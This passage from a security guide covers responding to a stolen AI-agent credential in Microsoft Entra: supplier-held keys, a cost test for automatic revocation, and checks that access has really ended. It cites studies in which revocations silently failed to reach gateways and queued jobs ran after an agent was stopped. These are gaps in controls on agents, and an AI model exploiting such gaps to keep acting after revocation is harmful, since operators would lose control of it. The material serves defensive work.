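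Agents that act alone have less support. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers a company's own applications, but only for requests to Microsoft Graph, so it wouldn't protect the merging agent's token for the customer database. It can end access when someone disables or deletes the application's account, when Microsoft rates the account as high risk, or when the application breaks a Conditional Access policy on location or risk. Microsoft's description doesn't mention agent identities, although Entra stores them as the same type of account.

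The invoicing application might be covered if it reads invoices through Graph. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command, Confirm-MgRiskyServicePrincipalCompromised, that marks an application as compromised and triggers revocation. The command works only if the application's tokens have the CAE marker, and blocking new sign-ins requires a separate policy. Michev.info's undated *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* gives a reason for caution. It describes a personal test in which an application could still send requests to Graph after its account was deleted.

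If the token is an ordinary one, disabling the user may still help. ERNW describes earlier tests by Fabian Bader in which Microsoft Graph sometimes refused ordinary tokens after an administrator had disabled or deleted the user. Disabling the support manager's account would also lock her out, but losing access for an hour may be worth it if the attacker is reading her mail through Graph.

### When a supplier holds the credential

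If the support agent came from a supplier's blueprint, the company couldn't replace the blueprint's certificate, because only the supplier controls it. The company could still disable the agent in its own tenant, remove its grants and block it with Conditional Access. It could also block the agent at the customer database, which would stop even access tokens the thief already had.

A supplier that owns an application can deactivate it in every customer's tenant at once, using a feature that a Microsoft roadmap entry lists as generally available since February 2026. The application then can't request new tokens, but existing tokens remain valid until their normal expiry. The entry describes applications in general, so the supplier should test whether the feature also works on an agent blueprint.

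If a supplier stores tokens for its customers' other services, as Drift did, customers should respond to an incident by revoking those tokens at the services that issued them, without waiting for the supplier. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to review every integration connected to Drift and replace its credentials. They also recommended searching the exposed data for secrets, using terms such as "AKIA", the prefix of long-term AWS access keys, and the addresses of company login pages.

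The company should ask the supplier:

- Which credentials did the attacker have, and from when?
- At what time did you replace or revoke each one?
- Which connected services did that cover? Drift's email tokens still worked after the first revocation.
- Can we have the log of every use of our tokens since the theft?

If the supplier can't answer, the company should leave the agent disabled and assume that the thief could use every permission it had.

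### Automatic or human-approved revocation

A program can disable an agent within seconds of an alert, while a person may take 20 minutes to look. But a program will also stop legitimate agents whenever the alert is wrong. Automatic revocation is worth it when

$$p \times s \times L > (1-p) \times C$$

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* is the cost of the theft if nobody acts until a person responds, *s* is the share of that loss that acting automatically prevents, and *C* is the cost of stopping a legitimate agent.

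Suppose that wrongly stopping the support agent costs $500 in staff time, and that a theft of customer records costs $50,000.

| | Automatic revocation is worth it if the alert is real at least |
|---|---|
| It prevents the whole loss | 1% of the time |
| It prevents a tenth of the loss | 9% of the time |
| It prevents the whole loss, but a wrong stop costs $50,000 | 50% of the time |

In the earlier example of a year of alerts, 29% of alerts on unapproved changes with a second suspicious event were real, compared with 2.8% of alerts on all unapproved changes. If automatic revocation prevents only a tenth of the loss, it makes sense when there is a second suspicious event, but not for every unapproved change.

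The share of harm that an automated response prevents can easily be small, for example if the alert arrives after the thief has finished exporting the data, or if the response revokes a refresh token while the thief is using an access token. Before automating the response, a company should make sure that the alert is fast and that the response ends access at the service that holds the data.

Stopping an agent by mistake can do more harm than the downtime alone. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* (CAE) warns that long-running operations in its identity software fail if a CAE event affects the account they use. If the merging agent stops halfway through the night, someone may have to work out which customer records it has already combined. An attacker could also set off false alarms deliberately, since anyone who can trigger a program that automatically disables agents can cause an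 outage.

Reversing a recent change usually causes less disruption than stopping an agent. The attacker added a secret to the invoicing application at 09:35. A minute later, probably nothing legitimate depended on it, so a program could have deleted it with little harm. Even if the secret had been a genuine replacement, an administrator would only have had to create another. Disabling the support agent would have stopped replies to customers, so the company might want a person to decide unless the database showed a bulk export in progress.

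Existing products automate some of this, mostly for human users. Slack can end a user's sessions when it detects an anomaly such as access through Tor, but the user can log back in immediately, and the feature doesn't apply to Slack apps. Microsoft Defender can automatically disable accounts and other assets involved in an OAuth attack, and administrators can unlock users that Microsoft has locked.

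An administrator who decides that an agent is compromised can select "Confirm compromise" in Entra's risky agents report. Microsoft says Entra then sets the agent's risk to high and applies any policy the company has already set up to block high-risk agents.

### Checking containment before restoring access

A successful reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the agent has lost access. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. Two receivers each accepted revocation messages for four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways.

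That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the revocation never reached its four gateways. Those gateways received 112 of the test's 225 requests and allowed all of them. The researchers chose this split in advance, so it doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in practice.

A repeat of the experiment used an AI agent that was free to choose its next action. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later requests. When it didn't, the gateways allowed 344 requests, 145 of which changed files or database records.

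The support company should therefore test at the services that hold the data:

1. **Try the old credentials.** From an isolated machine, use the old private key to request a token for the merging agent, then try the old refresh token with a valid new key. Entra should refuse both. Testing them separately matters, because if a refresh with both old credentials fails, that might mean only one of them has stopped working. The blueprint and both agents must be enabled for this test, or the refusals prove nothing, so the company should run it in a brief, closely watched window.
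2. **Look for the attacker's secret.** The responders don't know its value, so they can't try it. They should list the invoicing application's credentials through Microsoft's interface and check that only approved ones remain.
3. **Check for new tokens.** Microsoft lets administrators filter Entra's sign-in log by agent type. Apart from the company's own tests, there should be no successful sign-ins by the affected agents while they are disabled.
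4. **Check the data services.** After the last access token should have expired, the mail, file and database logs should show no more successful requests from the attacker. The company has to wait for late log entries before it can rely on this.
5. **Look for unfinished work.** The attacker may have used the agent to schedule a job, set up an automatic export or pass a task to another agent.

The last test is necessary because work can continue without the credential that started it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a job in another system's queue. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process stop, but the other system can still carry out the job. In the paper's simulations, an already scheduled action still ran when the operator only canceled the task or withdrew the agent's authority.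 It failed when the system due to run it also blocked it.

Zhu and Wang recommend recording the result as unknown if a system can't show whether any work remains. If an outside translation service can't list its pending jobs, the support company could record its result as unknown and keep the service disconnected until the jobs have finished or expired.

If the tests pass and the permissions match the baseline, the company can restore the support agent in stages. On the first day, the agent gets new credentials and permission only to read mail. Someone compares its run log with Entra's sign-in log and checks that an attempt to send a message fails. If there are no unexplained refreshes, the agent can send replies the next day and update records the day after. An administrator grants permission to erase records only when a customer asks for erasure, and afterwards checks that another erase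 request fails.
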